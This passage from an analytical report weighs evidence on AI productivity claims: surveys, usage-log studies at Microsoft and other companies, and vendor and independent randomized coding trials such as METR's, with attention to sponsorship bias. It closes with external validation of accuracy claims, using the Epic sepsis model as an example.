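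Surveys can also track change if the wording stays the same. Suppose AI makes people 1.2 times as productive one year and 1.5 times the next, and respondents always overstate the figure by a third. They will report 1.6 and then 2.0. Both figures are too high, but the proportional increase, 25%, is correct. This works only if the bias stays constant and the survey reaches similar people each time. If news about AI becomes more enthusiastic between the surveys, the bias may grow.

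In one survey, METR used the same wording to ask about the value of AI at three dates. The median respondent recalled a factor of 1.3 for March 2025, estimated 2 for March 2026 and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. Because respondents gave all three answers in one sitting, the answers show what they believed about the trend in early 2026. METR hopes to question the same people again, which would replace the prediction with a new estimate. It also recommends that AI companies ask about employees' gains from managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than the employees themselves. Finally, it suggests attaching real consequences to the question of what people would accept in exchange for giving up AI, by taking it away from some of them for a month.

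## Productivity estimates from company usage data

Software companies' systems log when an engineer opens an AI tool, when she proposes a code change, and when a colleague accepts it, so the records don't depend on anyone's memory. To make a productivity claim from these logs, an analyst chooses an output to count, estimates what it would have been without the tool, and attributes the difference to the tool.

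Usage logs are more useful for counting output than for showing how much of it the assistant caused. Suppose an engineer's accepted changes rise from 10 a month to 15 after she starts using an assistant, while colleagues who never use it go from 10 to 12 because a launch is approaching. If her output would have risen as theirs did without the assistant, the assistant raised it by 25% (from 12 to 15), not 50%. If she started using it because she had just moved to a project with more coding, the assistant may have added nothing.

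These studies usually measure output in *merged pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that a project has accepted. They are easy to count but vary widely in size, from correcting a spelling mistake to rebuilding a payment system.

### Microsoft's rollout of coding agents

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft from January 5 to April 29, 2026. The engineers used Anthropic's Claude Code and Copilot CLI from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Both are *command-line agents*, AI programs that take instructions in a text terminal and can edit files and run commands on their own. Other Copilot tools had been available to Microsoft's engineers for several years, so the study measures what the agents added to those tools, not the effect of AI as a whole.

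The main estimate covers engineers who used either agent in the week of January 5. To estimate what these adopters would have merged without the agents, the researchers built a *synthetic control*, a combination of other engineers' results that tracks the adopters' output before the rollout. They randomly divided a sample of engineers who never used either agent into ten groups and calculated each group's merged pull requests per engineer per day. They then fitted a statistical model to 461 days of data from before the rollout, predicting the adopters' output from that of the ten groups, and used it to predict the adopters' output over the next 115 days. The adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

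This method accounts for anything that affects both groups equally, such as a public holiday. The researchers checked it with a *placebo test* that treated October 6, 2025 as the rollout date. A sound model should show no effect at a false date, and theirs gave an estimate of −1.1% (−10.6% to +8.6%).

The placebo result supports the model, but it doesn't explain why people adopted the agents when they did. Some engineers may have tried an agent in January because they were starting a coding-heavy project, which would have raised their output anyway. The placebo test would miss this if they had started no such project in October. The comparison group could also bias the estimate. An engineer who went on long leave in February would merge little code and have little occasion to try an agent. If the engineers who never used one include many such people, the model will predict too little output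 for the adopters, and the 24% estimate will be too high.

The adopters weren't a random sample. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers who had created at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had created none. The strongest predictor was colleagues' use. Engineers had more than three times the odds of trying it if over a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager were using it. The statistical model can correct for a steady difference in output between adopters and others, but not for a change in output that was about to happen among adopters alone, with or without the tool.

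A second analysis compares each engineer's weeks with an agent to her own weeks without one, and adjusts for anything that affected the whole company in a given week. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50.1% more in weeks when they used one on five or more.

These figures are hard to interpret because an engineer's work also varies from week to week. Suppose an engineer merges one pull request per day of coding, and the agent has no effect. In a week with five days of coding, she uses the agent daily and merges five pull requests. In a week with two days of meetings, she doesn't use it and merges three. The comparison would show a gain of 67%. The researchers treat their result as an association because engineers may have had easier tasks in weeks when they used the agents heavily. They also cite an earlier study of Microsoft engineers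 that adjusted for effort and still found gains.

A substantial increase in merged pull requests seems likely, but the interval of 14.5% to 33.7% understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for bias from who adopted the tool and when. The study also doesn't measure the quality of the extra code.

### Copilot CLI against Claude Code

The researchers also compared Copilot CLI and Claude Code among engineers who had used only one of them. Copilot CLI users merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used it at all than in weeks when they didn't (23.0% to 26.8%). For Claude Code users, the increase was 11.4% (9.4% to 13.6%). Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the two increases, because the intervals are so narrow.

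Murphy-Hill and colleagues call the result surprising because public comparisons at the time generally rated Claude Code higher for autonomous work. They suggest that engineers may have used the two products for different tasks. They also suggest that Copilot CLI may better suit how Microsoft works, since Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes Copilot CLI, but is only a customer of the company that makes Claude Code.

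The two groups of users could also have differed in several ways:

- Microsoft made Copilot CLI widely available, but gave Claude Code to particular divisions and individuals. If those divisions combine more work into each pull request, the same amount of help would produce a smaller increase in the count.
- The comparison counts a week with one day of use the same as a week with five. If Copilot CLI's users opened it on more days, it would show a larger gain even if the two products were equally useful per day.
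- Excluding people who used both products removes engineers who tried each and could choose between them for each task.
- The researchers counted only pull requests in Azure DevOps, one of the systems Microsoft's engineers use. If Claude Code's users did more of their extra work elsewhere, the study would miss it.

This is also not a comparison between Microsoft's AI models and Anthropic's, because GitHub Copilot can run Anthropic's models. The researchers used Copilot, mostly with Claude Opus models, to draft their paper and write the analysis code.

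In their statement of interest, the researchers disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, encourages their use and owns GitHub. They say they were under no explicit pressure, but that their position may have shaped their questions, design and interpretation. Shortly after the study period, Microsoft announced internally that it would end most engineers' Claude Code licences and move those engineers to Copilot CLI. The product comparison therefore favours both a Microsoft product and a decision Microsoft had made before the paper came out, which makes it very weak evidence for a buyer choosing between the two products. The 24% estimate for both agents together also suits Microsoft, but the researchers tested it much more thoroughly.

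### A company that set out to double its output

A company that buys coding tools has less reason than Microsoft to overstate their benefits, though it may want its own strategy to look successful. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company gave the six researchers its internal records. Three of them did the work at Carnegie Mellon, two did it at Stanford, and one was independent.

 

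The company supplied all the data but took no part in the analysis or writing, and none of its employees is an author. Under their agreement with the company, the researchers can't name it. They also aren't allowed to share the data, so outsiders can inspect the analysis code but can't rerun it on the company's records. Hao He, the lead author, has since moved to Microsoft.

The company roughly met its goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Estimates of AI's share of this increase depend heavily on the method. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting Cursor or Claude Code with the change among colleagues whose use had stayed the same.

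| Estimate | Increase in pull requests |
|---|---|
| Company average, early 2025 to April 2026 | 109% |
| Average change after adoption, with one adjustment for the period after the mandate | 42% |
| The same, with an adjustment for every calendar month | 22% |
| Two methods that use only developers who have not yet adopted as controls | 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level |
| Adoption plus accumulated use at April 2026 levels, with monthly adjustments | 46% |

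He and colleagues prefer the 46% estimate, arguing that the stricter methods understate the effect because they treat the company-wide rise in early 2026 as a time trend, when growing AI use may have caused it. That is plausible, but most of the 46% comes from the link between accumulated use and output. As the researchers acknowledge, productive developers also accumulate more use, so some of that link may reflect the effect of productivity on use. The immediate jump at adoption, about 12%, is better supported.

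Developers who know their employer counts pull requests could also split their work into smaller ones. The researchers found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. However, with monthly adjustments, adoption raised the number of pull requests by about 15%, while the estimated 6% rise in total lines changed was indistinguishable from zero. Line counts are noisy, and more lines are not always better, so this doesn't show that developers gamed the target.

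Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but the 12% increase in older ones was not statistically significant. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure could miss code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

The count of merged pull requests also omits spending and review work. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Total pull requests more than tripled from early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company reached its target partly by checking less of the code by hand. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from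 about 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Anthropic has found a similar bottleneck among its own staff. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that output per person rose as employees adopted new AI tools, but that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce.

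### Gains that faded

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that shares three authors with the mandate study, found a much shorter-lived gain. It compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with 1,380 similar projects that did not, using Cursor configuration files in each project's public history to date adoption. Adopting projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. A further analysis suggested that these problems slowed later work.

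Some developers may have set up Cursor just as they began a burst of work that would have ended anyway, which could explain part of the early surge. The researchers matched projects on six months of past activity, but that doesn't show what developers planned to do next. A burst of work is a weaker explanation for the added complexity, which remained after the researchers adjusted for the pace of development.

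The estimated gain for Microsoft's engineers did not clearly decline over four months. It was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, with widely overlapping intervals. Murphy-Hill and colleagues offer two explanations for the contrast with the Cursor study. The 2026 agents are a newer kind of tool, and a project's average gain may fall as adoption spreads from the most enthusiastic developers to less interested ones. The projects in the Cursor study were also very different from Microsoft, with a median of three contributors. Because the Microsoft study did not measure code complexity, its engineers could be accumulating the same problems more slowly.

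### Time saved, estimated from conversations

Most work outside software produces nothing as easy to count as a pull request. Anthropic's estimate of an 80% time saving instead relies on Claude to judge time from transcripts. In response to one prompt, Claude estimates how many hours a competent professional would need for the task, assuming the right skills, background information and tools. In response to another, it estimates how many minutes the user spent, considering the number of messages, realistic reading and typing speeds, and any directly relevant work outside the chat. Claude can only guess at that outside work because the transcript doesn't show it.

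Anthropic checked the estimates of unaided time in two ways. It reworded the prompt and compared the answers on 1,800 conversations, which gave correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. This shows that Claude's estimates are consistent, but not that they are accurate. Anthropic then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. The gap was wider on a logarithmic scale, with correlations of 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, and overestimated more often overall.

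A correlation shows whether Claude can tell longer tasks from shorter ones, not whether its estimates are right on average. If Claude's estimates of unaided time were all twice the true figure, the correlation would be the same, but an apparent saving of 80% would really be 60%. The error would also inflate Anthropic's estimate that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which uses the logarithm of the time without AI divided by the time with it. That logarithm is 1.61 for an 80% saving and 0.92 for a 60% saving, so if every task had the same saving, the 1.8 points would fall to about 1.0, before any allowance for failed tasks. Neither check tested Claude's estimates of how long tasks took with its help, or its estimates for work outside software.

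Users' choice of tasks also affects these estimates. On METR's fixed set of benchmark tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about 2 hours. In the November 2025 conversations analysed in Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report, the equivalent figure was about 3.5 hours on the interface used mostly by businesses and about 19 hours on the chat service. Anthropic explains that users can break a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way, and that they bring tasks they expect Claude to do well.

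METR (2026) tried a similar method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff. It improved on one part of Anthropic's method by using the timestamps of typed messages to estimate how long people spent with the tool. OpenAI's GPT-5 estimated how long the successful work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times.

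METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gains. In most of 34 test cases, the model's estimate of unaided time was longer than the human estimate. One employee would not have done 3.5 of eight sampled pull requests without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time. Staff also do much of their work without Claude Code. If someone works four hours with a fourfold speedup and spends four hours in meetings, the day's work would have taken 20 hours without Claude Code instead of 8, an overall speedup of 2.5.

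### Statements against interest

A company's statement deserves more credit when it goes against the company's interest. Anthropic cut its growth estimate by a third or more after allowing for failed tasks, although a larger figure would have been better advertising. Murphy-Hill and colleagues reported that engineers who had used Copilot in their code editors had 12–15% lower odds of continuing with Copilot CLI than those who had not, a finding that also does not help sell the product.

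It can be hard to tell which findings would serve a company's interest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It adds that some parts of the research are becoming automated but humans remain involved.

A company that sells AI could have reasons to report either result. A large speedup might impress customers and investors, but it would be alarming in an assessment of the risk that humans lose control of AI, which is where this finding appears. The finding may therefore not be a statement against interest. Suppose a company with no speedup would report none 60% of the time, and a company with a large one would do so 10% of the time. A report of no speedup would then have a likelihood ratio of 6. If the wish to reassure regulators raised the 10% to 40%, the ratio would be only 1.5.

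In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave AI more credit, telling the Financial Times that AI systems helping to improve their successors had been a major factor in the quality of recent models and the faster pace of releases (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Executives have reason to emphasise such progress in interviews about successful products, just as companies have reason to play it down in safety assessments.

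Both statements could be true. AI might greatly speed up coding and debugging while computing power or human decisions still limit the pace of research as a whole. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. AI's contribution may also have grown between the report and the interview.

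## Randomized trials by vendors and by independent researchers

Usage logs make it hard to separate the effect of a coding assistant from the habits of the people who choose to use it. Random assignment solves this problem, but only for the people and tasks in the trial. Whoever runs the trial still chooses the task, the participants and the measure of success, and may decide whether to publish the result. Suppose an assistant halves the time it takes to write new code but makes no difference to work on old code. A vendor that tests only new code could run a sound trial and truthfully report a 50% time saving, while an equally sound trial on maintaining old code would find none. There are also many measures to choose from. Wittig and colleagues found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research on coding assistants, while individual studies typically used only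 five.

### Early trials with ties to vendors

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the best-known figure in this field, that GitHub Copilot makes programmers 56% faster. Two of its four authors worked for GitHub, which sells Copilot; one worked for GitHub's owner, Microsoft, and one for MIT. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelance programmers on Upwork to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and randomly assigned 45 of them to use Copilot. A programmer was finished once the code passed twelve automatic tests, which everyone could see in advance. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

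Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the other group's 161 (95% interval 21% to 89%). This is good evidence that Copilot sped up this job, but the job suited Copilot because it was short and self-contained and came with complete instructions. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that code for a basic web server is also likely to be common in the data such models learn from. The pay scale rewarded speed, and nobody assessed the quality of the code beyond the twelve tests.

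Dropout from the trial may have made Copilot's benefit look smaller than it was. Only 35 people in each group finished the task and the survey, so the averages leave out 10 of the 45 programmers with Copilot and 15 of the 50 without it. If Copilot helped some weaker programmers finish who would otherwise have given up, their slow times raised the average only in the Copilot group.

The participants also underestimated the gain, putting it at 35% on average. Programmers in the control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, gave the same average, so these estimates may have been based more on general expectations than on experience with the tool.

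*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary work instead of a set task. It combined experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. In 2022 and 2023 each company gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers some weeks or months before the others. Two of the six authors worked for Microsoft, including Sida Peng, who had led the web-server trial. According to MIT Sloan, Mert Demirer emphasised that the companies designed and ran the experiments, while he and his colleagues analysed the data.

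In the main result, developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. The intervals below and the weights come from the published standard errors. The weights show how much each company contributed to the combined figure.

| Company | Change in pull requests | 95% interval | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27% | +2% to +53% | 64% |
| Accenture | +18% | −19% to +55% | 30% |
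| Electronics manufacturer | +54% | −30% to +138% | 6% |
| Combined | +26% | +6% to +46% | 100% |

The estimates differ a lot between companies, but the intervals are so wide that chance could explain the differences. Almost two-thirds of the weight comes from the vendor's own staff, and neither of the other two experiments would be convincing alone.

The intervals are wide partly because many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered Copilot had signed up after two weeks. Reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%, but the company ended the experiment early, in April, because developers in the control group wanted Copilot too. To estimate the effect on actual users, Cui and colleagues essentially divided the difference in output between the groups by the difference in use. For example, if 40% of developers with the offer use Copilot, nobody in the control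 group does, and the group with the offer completes 10% more tasks, the estimated gain per user is 25%. This method assumes that the offer affects output only through use of the tool. It also magnifies noise, since a 4% chance difference in output would become a 10% effect.

The published version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* dates the study's first public registration to October 7, 2024, after all three experiments had ended, so readers cannot check which outcome and method the researchers had planned to use. A second method, which also used differences in who adopted Copilot and when, gave a combined gain of only 6%, lower than the experimental estimate. The experimental estimate is more credible because it depends on random offers rather than developers' own choices. At Accenture, the second method gave the higher estimate, 53% compared with 18% from the experiment.

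Cui and colleagues also report unfavorable results that a marketing department might have omitted. At Accenture, the share of successful compilations fell by 17% among Copilot users. Another Accenture experiment collapsed when layoffs affected 42% of its participants. The remaining data gave an estimated effect of −39%, with a very wide margin of error, and including it lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

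Google tested its internal AI tools in the summer of 2024. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 96 of the company's engineers to do a programming task with or without three AI features in Google's code editor. The engineers had to change ten files of unfamiliar code so that a fictional product would log its messages correctly. Those with AI took 96 minutes on average, and the others took 114. After adjusting for seniority and other differences, the researchers estimated that AI cut the time by 21%, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more.

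According to the abstract, AI "significantly shortened" the task. The difference was significant at the usual threshold in the simple comparison (*p* = 0.038) but not in the adjusted estimate (*p* = 0.086). By chance, more of the AI group (44%) than the control group (28%) normally coded for at least five hours a day, and people who coded that much were faster anyway. All nine researchers worked for Google, and they acknowledge the risk in evaluating their own team's tools. They also looked for a task that would use the full range of those tools. A separate team recruited the participants, which removed one opportunity for bias.

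### METR's trial with experienced programmers

METR, which had no coding tool to sell, ran a trial that Becker and colleagues published in July 2025. They recruited 16 experienced programmers at $150 an hour, partly through METR's professional contacts and partly by approaching active contributors to large open-source projects. On average the participants had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects contained more than a million lines of code.

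The participants listed tasks they wanted to do in their own projects, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. Because the list was fixed first, programmers could not make AI look better by splitting their work into smaller pieces, as they can when researchers count pull requests.

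The participants completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39% longer). The programmers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%.

Experts did no better than the programmers. A group of 34 economists predicted time savings of 39%, and a group of 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%. The programmers judged fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged the tool's effect. The evidence for that misjudgment is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown itself, because even if the tool added only 2% to task times, the low end of the interval, the programmers were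 wrong by 22 percentage points.

Becker and colleagues also watched and labelled 143 hours of screen recordings. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They were also idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

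A simple comparison of average times would have given a slowdown of 34%. Becker and colleagues reported a less surprising 19% because they adjusted for the tasks in the AI group being somewhat harder by chance, according to the programmers' own forecasts.

### Objections to the slowdown

Many people objected that the programmers did not know how to use the tools, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who had, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. But with 16 participants, these comparisons could easily miss a moderate benefit from practice. A programmer might also need hundreds of hours to learn when not to use the AI.

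The experiment may also have encouraged people to use AI where they normally would not, as some participants reported. But those who reported overusing AI slowed down about as much as the others, and programmers used no AI in about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks with labelled recordings.

The hourly pay rewarded slow work equally with and without AI, so it does not obviously explain the difference. The programmers also reported their own working times and knew when they had used AI. They believed that AI made them faster, so any bias from that belief would probably have made the AI tasks look shorter than they were.

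The programmers may have slowed down because they did more work on the tasks where they used AI, an explanation that Becker and colleagues list as unresolved. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on those tasks, which could mean extra features, more thorough tests or wordier code. But the programmers who said that AI had expanded their tasks slowed down less than the others, when they should have slowed down more if extra work were the cause.

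The most serious objection is that the result may not apply to other programmers. The participants needed little help in projects they knew so well, and they slowed down more on the tasks they were most familiar with. The AI also lacked much of the unwritten knowledge about those projects. Becker and colleagues accept this, and say that their results are compatible with large gains in small new projects or unfamiliar code. They also expected better models to change the result. The trial is good evidence that AI tools could slow down some skilled programmers in early 2025 without their noticing, but weak evidence about how the tools affect a beginner in 2025 or an expert in late 2026.

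### The follow-up and its minus signs

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks, and the programmers increasingly used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new programmers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. At these rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take returning programmers about 49 minutes with it and new programmers about 58, compared with 71 minutes at the rate in the first trial.

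METR describes the result as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread. A negative speedup would normally be a slowdown, but METR introduces the numbers as some evidence that AI made people faster. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) misreads the sign. The review lists the first trial as −19%, meaning a slowdown, and the follow-up as −18%, and concludes that the estimate for the original group was "essentially unchanged", when it had changed from a slowdown to a speedup.

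If the two estimates were independent, chance alone would produce a change at least this large only about 2% of the time. They are not fully independent because ten people took part in both trials, and those ten may differ from the six who did not return. Still, the reversal is unlikely to be only noise.

METR nevertheless calls its data "very weak evidence" for the size of the increase since early 2025, mainly because the trial was missing some programmers and tasks. More programmers now refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more people to refuse. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two.

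Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the other five, so its average saving is 25%. If she submits only one of the five tasks where it helps and all five of the others, the expected saving in the trial is about 8%. That is far too low for her work as a whole, even though the coin flip is fair.

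After the coin flip, some programmers were also less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI for it, and one finished none of his tasks without AI. If they abandoned the hardest tasks, the average time without AI would be too low, and AI would look worse than it was. People who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they worked on other things while they waited. Counting the waiting as working time would also make AI look worse.

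METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit. It adds that the exclusions seem to affect only a minority of programmers and tasks, which limits the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blog post that reanalyses the published data, estimates that AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample. The saving was 12% for tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. The programmer who gained most saved an estimated 25%.

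TFD then assumed that half the tasks and programmers were missing from the data and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable ones in it. This raised the overall saving to about 20%. TFD deliberately made choices that favoured a large effect, including the one-hour cut-off, so the figure illustrates how much selection could matter and is not a best guess. Even 20% would be too low if the missing tasks were more extreme than any in the data.

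This kind of selection can affect independent trials as well as vendor-run ones. Microsoft faced it in 2023, when its control group asked for Copilot. As more people come to depend on a tool, it becomes harder to keep a control group, and the people most willing to join one may be those who gain least from AI.

### Pooling the studies

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 estimates from 14 studies of programmers' productivity, ten of them randomized. The average effect was 0.33 standard deviations in favour of AI (95% interval 0.09 to 0.58). Results varied so much between studies that this average is a poor guide to any one workplace. By a standard calculation from the paper's figures, the true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to +1.4 standard deviations.

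The setting explained about a third of the variation. The average effect was 0.73 in laboratory studies, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Only the laboratory figure differed significantly from zero.

Maier and colleagues also rated each estimate's risk of bias, which depends on factors such as missing data and departures from the assigned treatment. The ten estimates with a higher risk averaged 0.50, and the six with a lower risk averaged 0.08. This difference is large but was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.089). All seven laboratory studies were in the higher-risk group, so the difference could reflect weak methods, the short, tidy tasks used in laboratories, or both.

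The risk-of-bias ratings do not consistently match sponsorship, either. Maier and colleagues rated the web-server trial and the three-company study as having a high risk of bias, but they gave Google's trial the same middle rating as METR's first one. They did not test whether effects were larger in trials with vendor involvement, so the pooled figures can't be used to answer that question.

They did look for a trend over time, and found that the pooled effect changed little as they added newer studies. They suggest that better models may therefore not be the main source of productivity gains. This inference is weak because a running average changes slowly, later studies may have tested AI on harder work, and their search ended in December 2025, before METR published its follow-up.

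### How much of the gap is due to sponsorship

The main trials differ in many ways besides who ran them. The table converts the three-company result from 26% more pull requests to 21% less time per pull request, so that the trials can be compared on one scale. This conversion assumes that developers worked the same hours.

| Trial | Researchers' ties | Work | AI tools | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
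| Peng and colleagues | GitHub, Microsoft, MIT | New web server | Copilot, 2022 | −56% (−89% to −21%) |
| Cui and colleagues | Microsoft and universities | Ordinary company work | Copilot, 2022–23 | −21% (−32% to −6%) |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google | Set task, unfamiliar code | Google's own, 2024 | −21% (−40% to +3%) |
| Becker and colleagues | METR | Own tasks, familiar code | Mostly Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
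| METR, returning programmers | METR | Own tasks | Various, from August 2025 | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| METR, new programmers | METR | Own tasks | Various, from August 2025 | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

Google's estimate and METR's first one differ by 40 percentage points. METR's two estimates for its original group differ by 37 points, although no vendor ran either trial. Newer tools, a different mix of tasks and the loss of some participants apparently changed METR's result by about as much as the gap between Google and METR. Sponsorship could therefore explain very little of that gap, but it could also explain a good part of it, since nobody has run the same trial with and without a vendor in charge.

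Developers' experience does not fully explain why the results differ. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers, which fits the slowdown among the experts in METR's trial. But in Google's trial, senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more than junior ones, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

Michels and colleagues suggest that the age of the code matters more, with real gains on new code that shrink or reverse on mature projects. The web-server trial and METR's first trial fit this idea. So do the results from the company that set out to double its output, where adopting AI raised output much more in newer code repositories than in older ones. METR's follow-up fits less well, because its new programmers gained less than the returning ones even though they came from a more varied set of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. However,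 selection may have hidden a larger gain, and the two groups' intervals overlap. Michels and colleagues note that no study they reviewed was designed to test the idea, and that none varied the model generation while keeping programmers' experience and task difficulty the same.

The sponsor often chooses the task, so it is misleading to treat the two as rival explanations. Peng and colleagues say that they used a standardized task to get a precise measurement, which is a legitimate reason, but a vendor that wanted a flattering number might have chosen the same task. If so, part of the apparent task effect is really a sponsorship effect, and no reanalysis of the data could separate the two. The task probably explains most of the difference between the 56% estimate and the two vendor-linked estimates of about 21%, since vendors were involved in all three trials.

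Vendors sometimes publish unflattering trials. According to Michels and colleagues, Anthropic randomly assigned 52 mostly junior engineers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without AI. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, a difference that was not statistically significant, and scored 17 percentage points lower on a test of what they had learned. Because Anthropic sells a coding assistant, this result deserves more trust than a favorable one from an equally small trial. The choice of measure also mattered, because recording only time would have missed the main drawback, the lower test scores.

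To measure the sponsorship effect directly, vendors and independent researchers would need to test the same tool on the same kinds of tasks, as different drug companies have tested the same pairs of drugs. Keeping the tool the same is difficult because vendors replace their models every few months, but keeping the tasks the same is easier. METR is considering a return to fixed tasks so that programmers can't hold back the work where AI helps them most, though the researchers would then have to choose the tasks themselves. It is also considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, so that people will accept working without AI. A third option is to assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would reduce the withholding of tasks, but METR expects that even more people would refuse to take part.

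## Accuracy claims tested by outsiders

Outsiders can check accuracy claims more easily than productivity claims, because they don't have to estimate how the work would have gone without AI. A hospital can compare a program's alarms with the patients who turned out to be ill, and a lawyer can look up the cases a research tool cites. A test like this, by outsiders on data the maker did not choose, is called *external validation*.

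### Accuracy and false alarms

Suppose a hospital uses a program on 10,000 patients. The program has a sensitivity of 60%, meaning it catches 60% of real cases, and a *false-alarm rate* of 4%, meaning it flags 4% of people without the condition (a specificity of 96%).

| Share of patients with the condition | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Overall accuracy |
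|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 108 | 72 | 393 | 22% | 95% |
| 10% | 600 | 400 | 360 | 63% | 92% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 94% | 78% |

If 1.8% of the patients have the condition, the program is 95% accurate overall, but almost four-fifths of its alarms are false. It wrongly flags only 4% of healthy patients, but there are so many of them that these false alarms far outnumber the cases it catches. A program that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate on the same patients. Overall accuracy is lowest when half the patients are ill, although that is when an alarm is most likely to be correct.

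The figures in the 1.8% row come from a real product. Wong, Currey and colleagues measured them at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, after setting the alarm's threshold to catch 60% of cases (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such models by the *AUC*, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

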